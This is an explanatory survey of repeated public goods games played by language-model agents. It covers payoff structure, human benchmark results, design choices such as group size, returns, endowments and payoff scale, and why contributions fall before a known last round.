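# Repeated public goods games for language-model agents: design choices, end-round effects and hidden endings

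## The public goods game and its use with language models

The public goods game is an experiment on cooperation in groups. Each player receives some tokens, privately decides how many to put into a shared pot, and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including any who contributed nothing. The group earns most when everyone contributes everything, but each player earns most by contributing nothing. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter, 2008) lists voting, paying taxes, teamwork and tackling climate change among the many situations outside the laboratory that have this structure.

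Experimenters usually repeat the game for several rounds with the same group, so that players can react to what the others did. Economists have run it with people for decades, and more recently researchers have used language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) as the players.

### Payoffs

Call the number of players N. In each round every player has an endowment of e tokens to keep or contribute, and player i contributes cᵢ of them. The multiplication factor r is the number by which the experimenter multiplies the pot. Then:

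payoff of player i = e − cᵢ + (r/N) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)

The first part, e − cᵢ, is what the player kept, and the rest is an equal share of the multiplied pot. The fraction r/N, called the marginal per-capita return (MPCR), is the amount each player, including the contributor, receives for each token contributed.

A player who moves one token from the private account to the pot gets back r/N tokens, so if r is smaller than N, the player loses 1 − r/N. This loss doesn't depend on what the others contribute, because the player receives the same amount from their contributions either way. Contributing nothing is therefore a dominant strategy in a single round, meaning it is the best choice whatever the others do. Everyone contributing nothing is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone.

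Each token contributed to the pot becomes r tokens divided among the N players, so the group's total earnings change by r − 1, a gain when r is above 1. The dilemma exists only when r is between 1 and N. If r is below 1, contributing lowers total earnings and nobody has a reason to do it. If r is above N, even a purely selfish player would contribute everything.

In a game with four players, 20 tokens each and r = 1.6, the MPCR is 0.4. For simplicity, suppose each player contributes either all 20 tokens or none. A player's payoff then depends on that choice and on how many of the other three contribute.

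| Other players who contribute all 20 | Payoff from contributing 20 | Payoff from contributing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 |

If all four players contribute in full, the pot of 80 tokens grows to 128 and pays 32 to each. If none contributes, each keeps 20. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute in full, the pot of 60 grows to 96 and everyone receives 24. The player who held back then has 44 tokens, while each contributor has 24. Contributing little or nothing while sharing in what others contribute is called free-riding. In every row of the table, the free-rider earns 12 tokens more than they would have by contributing. Compared with full cooperation, the other three players lose 8 tokens each, so the group as a whole is 12 tokens poorer.

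All of this concerns a single round. When the game is repeated, a player may have reason to contribute now so that others contribute later. How strong that reason is depends on what the players know about when the game ends.

### How people play

Groups in public goods experiments usually contribute some of their money but not all of it. Ledyard (1993) introduced the subject with a simple case in *Public Goods*, a survey of the experimental research. Four students receive $5 each and put any part of it in an envelope. The total is doubled and divided equally among them, so each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to its owner and $1.50 to the other three combined. Game theory predicts that nobody contributes, while a rival prediction from sociology and psychology is that altruism or group feeling leads everyone to contribute everything. According to Ledyard, total contributions generally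 come to between $8 and $12, or 40% to 60% of the group optimum of $20. Some students give nothing, some give all $5 and others give an amount in between.

Ledyard also warned that the game's results depend on how the experimenter sets it up. Even this small example involves at least twelve design decisions, including the number and education of the subjects and whether they may talk. For each of the twelve, at least one experimenter had found a significant effect on contributions, but for many of them, others had found no effect or the opposite effect.

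*Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003) is a meta-analysis of 27 studies, selected from 349 candidates and covering 711 groups. Groups cooperated more when the MPCR was higher, when players could communicate, when the same people stayed together, and when the instructions framed the decision positively. They cooperated less when endowments were unequal or when players had taken part before. Asking players before the game what they expected others to do also lowered contributions. Asking a language model to state its expectations before it chooses might have a similar effect, though the finding may not carry over from people.

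When the game repeats, contributions typically start near half the endowment and then gradually fall, a pattern called decay. The experiment by Herrmann and colleagues is a convenient reference point because it used the same numbers as the worked example, with groups of four, 20 tokens per round and a return of 0.4. They ran it over ten rounds with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 places around the world. Groups stayed fixed, players were anonymous, and after each round the players learned what the others had contributed.

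In the basic version of that experiment, average contributions over the ten rounds ranged from 4.9 tokens in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen, roughly a quarter to somewhat over half of the endowment. Contributions declined over the rounds almost everywhere. In a second version, players could pay to reduce one another's earnings, and contributions held steady or rose, though their levels varied widely from place to place. The version without punishment, where contributions declined, is the most relevant to a study of endings.

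Teo (2026), in the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reanalysed one of the 16 pools, 96 students in St. Gallen, and found that their contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. They contributed 10.1 tokens on average over all ten rounds, so a straight line with that slope would run from about 14 tokens in the first round to about 6 in the last. This pool evidently started well above half the endowment. Teo also gives a human average of about 3.0 tokens in the final round, citing Herrmann's experiment and an earlier one. If that figure holds for St. Gallen, contributions there fell faster at the end than the overall trend suggests.

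Conditional cooperation, which means contributing more when others do or are expected to, partly explains the decay. Chaudhuri (2010), in *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments*, reports that many participants behave this way. Such players cut back when they meet free-riders. Contributions can fall further in the last round or rounds if players know the game is ending. Economists call this extra change the end-round effect, and some experimenters avoid it with a hidden-horizon protocol, which is any rule that keeps players from knowing which round will be the last.

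### How a language model plays

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and produces a continuation. To use one as a player, a researcher writes a program that describes the game in a prompt, sends it to the model and treats the reply as a move. Lu, Aleta and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research*, contrast this with older computer simulations of cooperation, in which the programmer had to fix each agent's rule of behaviour in advance, such as conforming to what those around it do. With a language model, the programmer specifies the situation and the model chooses what to do.

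The prompts that Teo published, for example, again use the four-player design with 20 tokens and ten rounds. The prompt first gives the number of players and rounds, then the rules that a player may put any whole number of tokens from 0 to 20 in the pot and that "each pot token returns 0.4 to each of you". It also includes the information that the same four participants stay together and see one another's contributions, and it assigns the model an identity, such as participant P1. It ends with instructions to give a decision as the word "ANSWER" followed by a number.

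The program sends such a prompt for each of the four players. A short piece of code called a parser extracts the contribution from each reply, and the program applies the payoff formula. It then builds the next round's prompts, which repeat the rules and add a line of history. In one of Teo's examples, the player put in 12 tokens, the others put in 10, 14 and 8, and the player earned 25.6, which is the 8 tokens kept plus 0.4 times the pot of 44. The cycle repeats until the program stops the game.

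The model has no memory of earlier rounds apart from the text it receives, so the researcher decides what information about those rounds to include. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) added the total contributed, the model's own gain and its accumulated points to each model's existing text after every round. In one setup, they stated the rules only at the start and accepted only a single whole number between 0 and 10 in reply. In another, they asked the model for its reasoning before each contribution.

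The fixed answer format matters because models do not always state a clear choice. Lu and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma experiment with GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, in which about 28% of the replies contained no clear choice. Dropping such replies may remove a particular kind of player from the sample. Base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, need a different method. Teo ended the prompt just before the number, after the words "participant P1 places", so that the model's continuation would supply the contribution.

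Running the game this way is cheap enough to collect far more decisions than anyone could from paid volunteers. Teo simulated 24 groups of four over ten rounds for each of 360 combinations of settings, such as model size and prompt wording. This produced 960 decisions per combination and roughly 346,000 in total. These decisions do not come from independent people, because the four players in a group are copies of one model. Any differences between them in the first round come from the randomness with which the model picks its words, which researchers adjust with a setting called temperature.

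### Why this game, and to what end

The public goods game is closely related to the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game of cooperation, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. It has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma when two players start with 10 points each and r = 1.6, the values Long and Teplica used, and each must contribute all or nothing. If both contribute, each earns 16, and if neither does, each earns 10. If only one contributes, the contributor earns 8 and the free-rider earns 18.

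The public goods game shows degrees of cooperation. A player who contributes 12 tokens, then 10, then 7 is visibly withdrawing, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the same player might register as cooperating until the round in which they switch outright. This is an advantage for research on how games end, because a slow decline and a sudden drop in the last round look different on a scale from 0 to 20. Long and Teplica give much the same reason for their choice, saying that points contributed are a concrete measure of cooperation and that repeated rounds show how it develops.

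The game also extends to groups of any size, and larger groups change the strategic problem. A player who stops contributing in response to a free-rider punishes only the free-rider in a pair, but in a group of four also hurts two other players, who may have been contributing all along and may now cut back in turn.

Researchers who have language models play this game have two different aims, and the same result can be a success for one and a failure for the other. Some want to simulate people. Lu and colleagues note that experiments with models cost less than experiments with human subjects, give the researcher more control, are easier to repeat, and avoid some of the ethical problems. These researchers judge a model by how closely its choices resemble human ones. Teo argues that matching averages is not enough, and Ledyard's mixed groups show why. A group in which two players give 20 tokens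 and two give nothing has the same average as a group in which all four give 10, but only the first contains free-riders. Teo therefore compares the full distribution of the models' contributions in each round with that of the St. Gallen students.

Other researchers study how the agents themselves behave, because companies may soon deploy many of them together. Long and Teplica consider settings such as supply chains, where AI agents could deal with one another under little human oversight. They told models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing themselves. This changed how much the models contributed, though by much less after the researchers reworded the prompts. For this purpose, a model doesn't need to behave like a student. An agent that contributed all 20 tokens in every round would poorly represent the participants in St. Gallen, but other agents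 could still profit from cooperating with it or easily exploit it.

The researcher's aim also affects how the game should end. A researcher simulating an experiment in which people knew the number of rounds has to tell the model that number, or the comparison with the human data fails. A researcher evaluating agents for deployment can choose the ending they are likely to face in use, and agents that work together for months may not know which exchange will be their last.

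## Setting group size, returns and endowments

The marginal per capita return (MPCR) is the multiplication factor divided by group size, so two public goods games with the same factor can give players very different incentives. Long and Teplica multiplied the pot by 1.6 for two players, so each contributed token returned 0.8 tokens to its contributor. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a study in which language models could also punish and reward one another, used the same factor with seven players. If all seven share one pool, each contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to its contributor.

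The table compares these games with Teo's and with four other designs. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used groups of ten. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) used groups of three at three values of r. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues, 2025) imitated several laboratory experiments, including one with three players. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), each of three players has a single point to contribute or keep. The last column shows how many players must contribute everything for each contributor to earn more than if nobody had contributed, assuming equal endowments.

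| Design | Players (N) | r | MPCR | Loss per token contributed | Contributors needed for each to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huynh and colleagues, high r | 3 | 2.9 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 2 |
| Long and Teplica | 2 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Huynh and colleagues, middle r | 3 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | 3 | 1.6 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 2 |
| *The Memory Curse* | 3 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3 |
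| Teo | 4 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Huynh and colleagues, low r | 3 | 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 3 |
| Hu and colleagues | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 4 |
| *Corrupted by Reasoning*, one pool | 7 | 1.6 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 5 |

Hu and colleagues used nearly twice Teo's multiplication factor, yet their agents got less back for each token contributed. If one model contributes 70% of its endowment with a single partner and another contributes 30% in a group of seven, the difference may come entirely from the incentives rather than the models.

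### Group size and the return on a token

A researcher can't change group size alone, because enlarging the group means either letting the MPCR fall or raising r to hold it constant. If Teo's game grew from four players to eight with r still at 1.6, the MPCR would halve to 0.2. Keeping it at 0.4 would take an r of 3.2, and each contributed token would then add 2.2 tokens to the group's earnings instead of 0.6.

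*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) compared groups of four and ten people at MPCRs of 0.3 and 0.75. Contributions were higher at 0.75 in both group sizes. At the same MPCR, groups of ten contributed at least as much as groups of four. So when larger groups cooperate less, the lower return on each token is a likelier reason than the number of people. Zelmer's meta-analysis is consistent with this, since it lists the MPCR, but not group size, among the factors with a significant effect.

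Huynh and colleagues varied the return, r, for language models in groups of three. In each round an agent either contributed 10 tokens or kept them. At r = 1.1, contributing cost the agent 6.33 tokens and raised the group's total earnings by only 1. At r = 2.0 the cost was 3.33 and the group's gain was 10, and at r = 2.9 the cost was 0.33 and the gain was 19. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large played ten rounds in English and in Vietnamese, and the agents knew the number of rounds in advance. In most rounds, all three models cooperated more at higher r in both languages. Cooperation began at roughly 40% to 60% and then declined, with a steeper early drop in Vietnamese.

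The direction of this result is more secure than its size. The researchers planned ten runs for every combination of model, language and r, but their averages come from eight runs for Claude, ten for Mistral and six for GPT-4o. They also gave agents cooperative or selfish personalities, and the selfish agents contributed about 2% of the time at most, so any overall rate depends on the mix of personalities. Because N stayed at three, a higher r both reduced the contributor's loss and increased the group's gain. The agents may have responded to either change, or just to a bigger multiplier in the prompt.

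Their payoff formula also leaves out the endowment. At r = 1.1, a lone contributor's payoff is −6.33, whereas the formula in the previous section would give 3.67. Adding 10 to every payoff doesn't change the incentives, but it turns a loss into a small positive payoff. People often treat the two differently, and a model trained on human writing might do the same.

Other experiments have found much less response to incentives. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players each received 40 units for a whole ten-round game and could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool each round. If the pool ended below 120, all of them lost their savings with a stated probability. Four of the five models contributed about an equal share of the target at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could only lower their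 payoff. Neutral wording did not change this, though most models contributed less at zero risk when the prompt specified that only their own payoff mattered. The paper also cites work in which contributions to a public good stayed the same even when the good returned nothing.

These findings suggest that running some games with an MPCR of zero would be an easy control for any public goods experiment. If a model contributes as much in those games as it does at an MPCR of 0.4, its contributions at 0.4 are no evidence that the return influenced them.

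### Equal and unequal endowments

Besides the return, the researcher has to choose how many tokens each player receives in a round, whether everyone receives the same number, what units the payoffs appear in, and whether earnings carry over into the next round. Some of these choices make no difference in standard theory but may affect how language models play.

Giving every player more tokens doesn't change the MPCR or the dominant strategy, but it lets researchers measure cooperation more finely. Players in *The Memory Curse* have a single point each, so they can only contribute all or nothing, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

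Sreedhar and colleagues varied both the size and the equality of endowments in single-round games played by GPT-4o-mini, with three players and r = 1.6. In equal groups, all three players had $20, $50 or $80. In mixed groups, one player had each amount. Average contributions, as a share of the player's endowment, were as follows:

| Endowment | Equal groups | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 39% | 35% |
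| $50 | 48% | 42% |
| $80 | 63% | 44% |

The incentives do not explain the increase from 39% to 63% across the equal groups, because three players with $80 each play the same game as three players with $20 each, with every amount multiplied by four.

Mixed endowments change how much each player can gain from cooperation, although the MPCR is 0.53 for all three players. If everyone in a mixed group contributed everything, the pot of $150 would grow to $240 and pay each player $80. The player who started with $20 would quadruple their money, but the player who started with $80 would gain nothing. At the average rates in the table, the $80 player would finish with about $78.50 and the $20 player with about $46.70.

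According to Sreedhar and colleagues, this result matches an earlier experiment that gave people the same amounts, in which only those with $80 contributed much less in mixed groups. It is also consistent with Zelmer's finding that unequal endowments lower contributions. But the simulation was small, with five games in each equal condition and either five or ten mixed games (the paper gives both numbers). The fall from 63% to 44% among players with $80 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, but not in a two-sided test (p = 0.065).

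### The scale of the payoffs

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number does not change any player's best choice. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether it changes what models do. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, not a public goods game, and stated the payoffs as penalties to minimise. In the basic version, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets a penalty of 10 and the defector gets none.

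The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. Two copies of a model played each game for ten rounds and knew the number of rounds in advance. The experiment covered five models and five languages, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten factors.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Difference in points |
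|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | 8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | 24 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | 64 |

Grok might seem selfish when tested at one scale and highly cooperative at another. Grok and GPT cooperated more as the penalties grew beyond fractions, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. Averaging the five models reduces the difference between scales to 15 points and hides most of the change.

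The largest changes came at the smallest scales, where the penalties were fractions of 1. Han and colleagues could not separate the effects of small amounts and decimal notation, and some of the change may be due to misreading. In an earlier, smaller test of the same game, Huynh and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximise its penalties when it played in Vietnamese with penalties at a tenth of their usual size.

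The scale of the units also changed the effect of the instructions. Han and colleagues told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish, by 46 points in Gemini's case. At the larger scales, Gemini cooperated 22 points more when told it was cooperative.

Within each model, the scale effect differed between languages by a factor of about two, and it was largest in English for four of the five models. It's hard to know how much of this is due to language, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told agents to maximise a reward, so their instructions were contradictory.

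This evidence is reason enough to use whole tokens and to be careful when comparing a game played for 1 point with one played for 20, though it doesn't establish how large the effect would be in a public goods game.

### Carrying wealth from round to round

In most experiments with people, players get a fresh endowment in every round. Hu and colleagues instead gave each agent 10 tokens at the start and let it carry its accumulated tokens into each later round. With r = 3, if all ten agents contribute everything, each agent's wealth triples every round. After ten rounds, each agent has 10 × 3¹⁰, or 590,490, tokens. With a fresh 10 tokens each round, full contribution would pay each agent 30 tokens per round, or 300 over ten rounds.

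| Round | Wealth at the start, if all contribute fully | Cost to one agent of contributing it all | The same cost with fresh endowments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 810 | 567 | 7 |
| 10 | 196,830 | 137,781 | 7 |

The stakes in the last round are thus nearly 20,000 times those in the first. An agent that stops contributing in round ten may be reacting to the ending or to the size of the sum. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because payoff scale affects other models.

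Carry-over also produces inequality. Suppose one agent keeps its 10 tokens in the first round while the other nine contribute everything. The pot of 90 grows to 270 and each agent receives 27, so the free-rider has 37 tokens and the others have 27. The free-rider therefore starts the second round 10 tokens ahead, whereas fresh endowments would have given everyone an equal start. If all ten agents then contribute the same share of their tokens, the gap shrinks by that share, because everyone receives the same amount from the pot. The gap disappears if they contribute everything, falls to 5 tokens if they contribute half, and stays at 10 if they contribute nothing.

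The value of an early contribution also depends on whether wealth carries over between rounds. With fresh endowments, a player loses 0.7 tokens on each token contributed and recovers the loss only if the contribution leads others to give more. With carry-over, an early contribution can bring a net gain even when the others follow a fixed rule, because it makes them richer and they contribute part of the extra wealth in later rounds.

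In the second-to-last round, contributing an extra token costs an agent 0.7 tokens and gives the other nine agents 0.3 each, or 2.7 in total. If they contribute a share s of their wealth in the last round, the pot receives an extra 2.7s tokens and returns 0.3 × 2.7s = 0.81s to the original contributor. That exceeds the cost of 0.7 if s is above about 86%. One round earlier, the required share falls to about 34% because the money can pass through the pot twice before the game ends. Contributing in the last round is always a loss because there is no later pot.

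When endowments carry over between rounds, an agent has a reason to contribute less as a known ending approaches, even if no other agent reacts to what it does. That reason doesn't exist when each round starts with a fresh endowment, so end-round effects from the two kinds of game are not directly comparable.

Finally, carry-over makes the size of a contribution hard to interpret. If every agent contributes half its wealth in each round, wealth doubles from round to round, and each agent's contribution grows from 5 tokens in the first round to 2,560 in the tenth. An agent that cuts its share to a quarter in the tenth round still contributes 1,280 tokens, which is 256 times its first contribution even though the share has halved. Hu and colleagues analysed contributions as shares of current wealth. They then added a separate one-round game with 10 tokens, where accumulated wealth could not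 affect the result.

Sreedhar and colleagues also ran a five-round game with four players, in which earnings carried over from an initial $20. When the game was called the "Teamwork Game", agents contributed 75% in the first round and 55% in the fifth. The paper gives both figures as percentages of the initial endowment, which could mean the original $20 or the amount available at the start of the round. If players contributed half their wealth on average, the average player would have about $57 by the fifth round. A 55% contribution would then be $11 under the first reading, less than a fifth of the player's wealth, and $31 under the second.

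### Survival, delayed returns and scarcity

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) uses a test environment, MoralSim, in which two players receive endowments that vary from round to round. In half of the configurations, a player whose payoff falls below 20 goes bankrupt and the game ends early. Contributing lowers a player's own payoff in the current round, so this threshold gives players another reason to contribute less.

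Averaged across all configurations, including a prisoner's dilemma, every model cooperated less under this threat. The public goods results were more mixed. In the neutrally worded version, with a partner who always contributed everything, the contribution from OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 29% of its endowment to nothing. Five other models contributed 1 to 7 percentage points less, Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed 7 points more, and two models contributed nothing with or without the threat. In a scenario about environmentally safe production, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 88% to 6%, but Llama 3.3 rose from 68% to 94%. Each figure comes from five runs, and results often varied widely between runs, so the overall direction is more reliable than the individual changes.

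Two features of MoralSim limit comparison with other public goods games. In its morally worded scenarios, the pool pays out only what the players put in, so r is 1 and contributing moves money from one player to the other without creating any. Players in these scenarios can also fall below the threshold of 20 only in rounds where the endowment is below 40, because a player who contributes everything to a partner who contributes nothing is still left with half the endowment.

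In *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games*, contributions bring no return at first, and the group has to absorb these early losses before it reaches a profitable phase. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents tended to free-ride and got stuck, while groups of Llama3-8B agents reached the profitable phase. Messages with specific numerical commitments raised cooperation substantially, but vague slogans helped little. Mixed populations were more likely to escape the deadlock. The paper attributes the contrast to Qwen's stronger reasoning, but the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The delay in returns matters for the design of endings because a group that has not reached the profitable phase shortly before a known last round has no reason to keep contributing.

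*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) directly compares scarcity and abundance in a related game, in which players draw on a shared resource. Four copies of a model each managed their own electricity supply and shared an energy reserve. Each agent could store energy, contribute to the reserve, reduce its demand or request energy. The researchers held total demand constant and changed how fast the reserve refilled. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than the fastest rate of refilling, and all overused it when demand was higher. With demand 20% above that rate, the average reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds five and seven, although the researchers calculated that the agents could have sustained the reserve.

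This is good evidence that the same models can preserve a shared resource in one environment and exhaust it in another. It doesn't carry over easily to the public goods game, where the pot empties every round and a low contribution does no lasting damage. Sreedhar's groups with $20 and $80 per player are closer in form, but their players had no needs to meet, so having less money caused them no hardship.

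A public goods version could combine a fixed need with different endowments. Suppose players need 15 tokens per round and the MPCR is 0.4. If a player contributes everything and the others contribute nothing, an endowment of 40 tokens returns 16, which covers the need, while an endowment of 20 returns only 8. The MPCR is the same in both conditions, so a difference in the share contributed would be easier to attribute to scarcity.

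### What to hold fixed and what to vary

To compare known and hidden endings, a researcher should keep the group size, r, the endowments and the units the same in every condition. The safest choice is to give all agents equal endowments and renew them each round, because this makes each round financially identical to the last. Groups of four with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4 also allow a direct comparison with the human data of Herrmann and colleagues.

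The MPCR is the most useful setting to vary alongside the horizon. An end-round effect can appear only if contributions are still above zero near the end, so a model that already contributes nothing by round five can't show one. A model that contributes everything at every MPCR may be following a habit. Testing two MPCRs, such as 0.4 and 0.75, and running a few games at zero would help distinguish these cases. If group size varies too, the experiment needs one version with r held constant and another with the MPCR held constant.

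A smaller check on payoff scale is also worthwhile, for example repeating some games with 200 tokens instead of 20. Carry-over, survival thresholds and delayed returns belong in separate experiments because they interfere with the ending that the researcher is trying to study. Carry-over and delayed returns make a contribution's value depend on how many rounds remain, and a survival threshold can end the game early.

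## Why contributions fall before a known last round

If players get a fresh endowment each round and the payoffs stay the same, the only things that change between rounds are what players have seen one another do and how many rounds are left. Game theory predicts that selfish players who know how many rounds are left will never contribute. People contribute anyway, and only part of the later decline in their contributions is due to the ending.

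### Backward induction

In the four-player game with an MPCR of 0.4, played for ten rounds, a player loses 0.6 tokens in a round for each token they contribute. A player who cares only about their own earnings will accept this loss only if contributing leads the others to contribute more later.

No round follows round ten, so every such player contributes nothing in it. The only reason to contribute in round nine would be to encourage contributions in round ten, but nobody will contribute in round ten whatever happens in round nine. So everyone contributes nothing in round nine too. A contribution in round eight could then affect only rounds nine and ten, where contributions will be zero anyway. The same argument applies to round seven, and so on back to round one. Economists call this backward induction. Andreoni (1988) points out in *Why Free Ride?* that contributing nothing in every round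 is the unique equilibrium of such a game.

Strictly applied, backward induction predicts zero contributions in every round rather than a decline. A group whose contributions start at 12 tokens and fall to 2 departs from that prediction in every round, and most at the start.

The argument assumes that players maximise their own payoffs. It also assumes that this fact and the timing of the last round are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. In round ten, the last round, the argument needs only that each player is selfish and knows the game is ending. In round nine, each player must also know that the others are selfish, or they might hope to influence what the others do in round ten. In round eight, they must know that the others know this too. Each step back adds a layer, so the argument for round one needs nine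 layers of knowledge about the other players.

*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a theoretical paper on games whose length is not common knowledge, shows that a very slight departure from the third premise is enough to make cooperation possible in equilibrium. Laboratory experimenters often read the instructions aloud so that each participant knows what the others have heard. A prompt that gives a language model the number of rounds doesn't provide this shared knowledge unless it adds that the other players have the same information.

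### Contributing while others may reciprocate

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, relaxed the second premise. In their model, one player thinks there is a small chance that the other plays tit-for-tat instead of maximising payoffs. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

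Long and Teplica's two-player game shows why a small chance can matter. As before, each player earns 16 points if both contribute everything and 10 if neither contributes anything. If only one contributes, that player earns 8 and the free-rider earns 18. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and the partner either contributes for as long as the player does or never contributes.

| Player's plan | Total if the partner reciprocates | Total if the partner never contributes |
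|---|---|---|
| Contribute until the partner fails to | 160 | 98 |
| Never contribute | 108 | 100 |

Contributing risks 2 points for a possible gain of 52, so it is the better of these two plans if the chance of a reciprocating partner is above 1 in 27, or about 4%. The break-even chance rises to 8% with five rounds left and 33% with two. In the last round, keeping everything earns more whatever the chance. Even a player certain of having a reciprocating partner would earn the most, a total of 162 points, by contributing for nine rounds and keeping everything in the tenth.

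Kreps and colleagues showed that a selfish player also has a reason to imitate a reciprocator. A single defection would reveal that the player is selfish and end the cooperation, but a partner who has seen only cooperation can't be sure which type the player is. Two selfish players can therefore cooperate for most of a long game, and the number of rounds in which either defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the game's length.

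With the payoffs above and a 10% chance of tit-for-tat, their formula implies that the player with this reputation will always return the partner's cooperation while more than 42 rounds remain. This threshold is the same whether the game has 50 rounds or 500. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is loose, so cooperation may continue with far fewer than 42 rounds left.

Cooperation can survive even when the partner knows for certain that the player is selfish, as long as the player isn't sure that the partner knows. Other kinds of doubt are less effective at sustaining cooperation. If the players are unsure only whether one of them enjoys mutual cooperation, cooperation still unravels. If each is unsure about the other, cooperation becomes possible but not certain. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation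 model directly with people and judged that it predicted behaviour well.

The same reasoning applies to groups, although one player has less influence there. In the four-player game, a player who contributes all 20 tokens loses 12 on net. Each token the others contribute returns 0.4 to that player, so recovering the loss requires inducing the other three to contribute 30 more tokens in total over the rest of the game. With nine rounds left, that is about one extra token per person per round. With one round left, it is ten extra tokens from each person, and in the last round the loss can no longer be recovered. A strategic player therefore contributes early and cuts back as the end approaches.

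### Three causes of decline

Contributions might fall over ten rounds because players withdraw strategically. Players may also contribute at first because they misunderstand the game, then stop when they discover that free-riding pays more. Conditional cooperators may understand the incentives and still cut back because others contributed less than they had hoped.

All three produce a downward curve, but they respond differently to changes in the experiment.

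| Cause | Requires a known last round | Requires a group that stays together | If the game unexpectedly restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the incentives | No | No | Contributions stay low |
| Conditional cooperators reacting to low contributions | No | No | Contributions recover if players expect a fresh start |
| Strategic withdrawal | Yes | Yes | Contributions recover |

Strategic withdrawal is the only cause that depends on the ending, so it alone produces an end-round effect. That effect includes reductions by players who aren't acting strategically themselves. For example, a conditional cooperator may contribute less in round ten because they expect the others to withdraw. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) cites two experiments that separated pessimism about others from the loss of future interaction. Both found that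 people cooperated mainly for strategic reasons.

### Reshuffled groups and a surprise restart

Andreoni tried to remove the opportunity for strategy to see how much people would still contribute. His participants were economics students in groups of five, with 50 tokens each per round and an MPCR of 0.5. They knew there would be ten rounds, and after each round they learned only their group's total contribution. Thirty participants, the Partners, stayed in the same group throughout. The other 40, the Strangers, joined a new randomly chosen group every round. A Stranger has little reason to build a reputation, since every round is in effect a last round. If strategy explains early contributions, Partners should contribute more than Strangers until near the end, and both should contribute nothing in round ten.

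Partners instead contributed less than Strangers in every round, averaging 16.6 tokens against 20.7. In round ten, 70% of Partners and 42.5% of Strangers contributed nothing. The nine Partners who still contributed gave 19.4 tokens on average, and five of them had free-ridden in an earlier round, so those five presumably knew that free riding earned more. Andreoni reports the difference between Partners and Strangers as highly significant, but his test treats every choice as independent. The 30 Partners formed only six groups, and the members of each group influenced one another for ten rounds.

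His figures also show how hard it is to identify an end-round effect by eye.

| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | 24.1 | 18.4 | 11.2 | 13.7 | 5.8 |
| Strangers | 25.4 | 23.1 | 19.7 | 14.0 | 12.2 |

Partners cut their contributions by 7.9 tokens between rounds nine and ten, while Strangers cut theirs by only 1.8. Most of this difference arises because the Partners' round-nine average was unusually high and the Strangers' was unusually low. A straight line through the first nine rounds would put Partners at 9.8 tokens in round ten and Strangers at 15.0. Partners came in 4.0 tokens below their line and Strangers 2.8 below theirs, so the raw drops overstate the evidence that Partners, who had a strategic reason to withdraw, did so.

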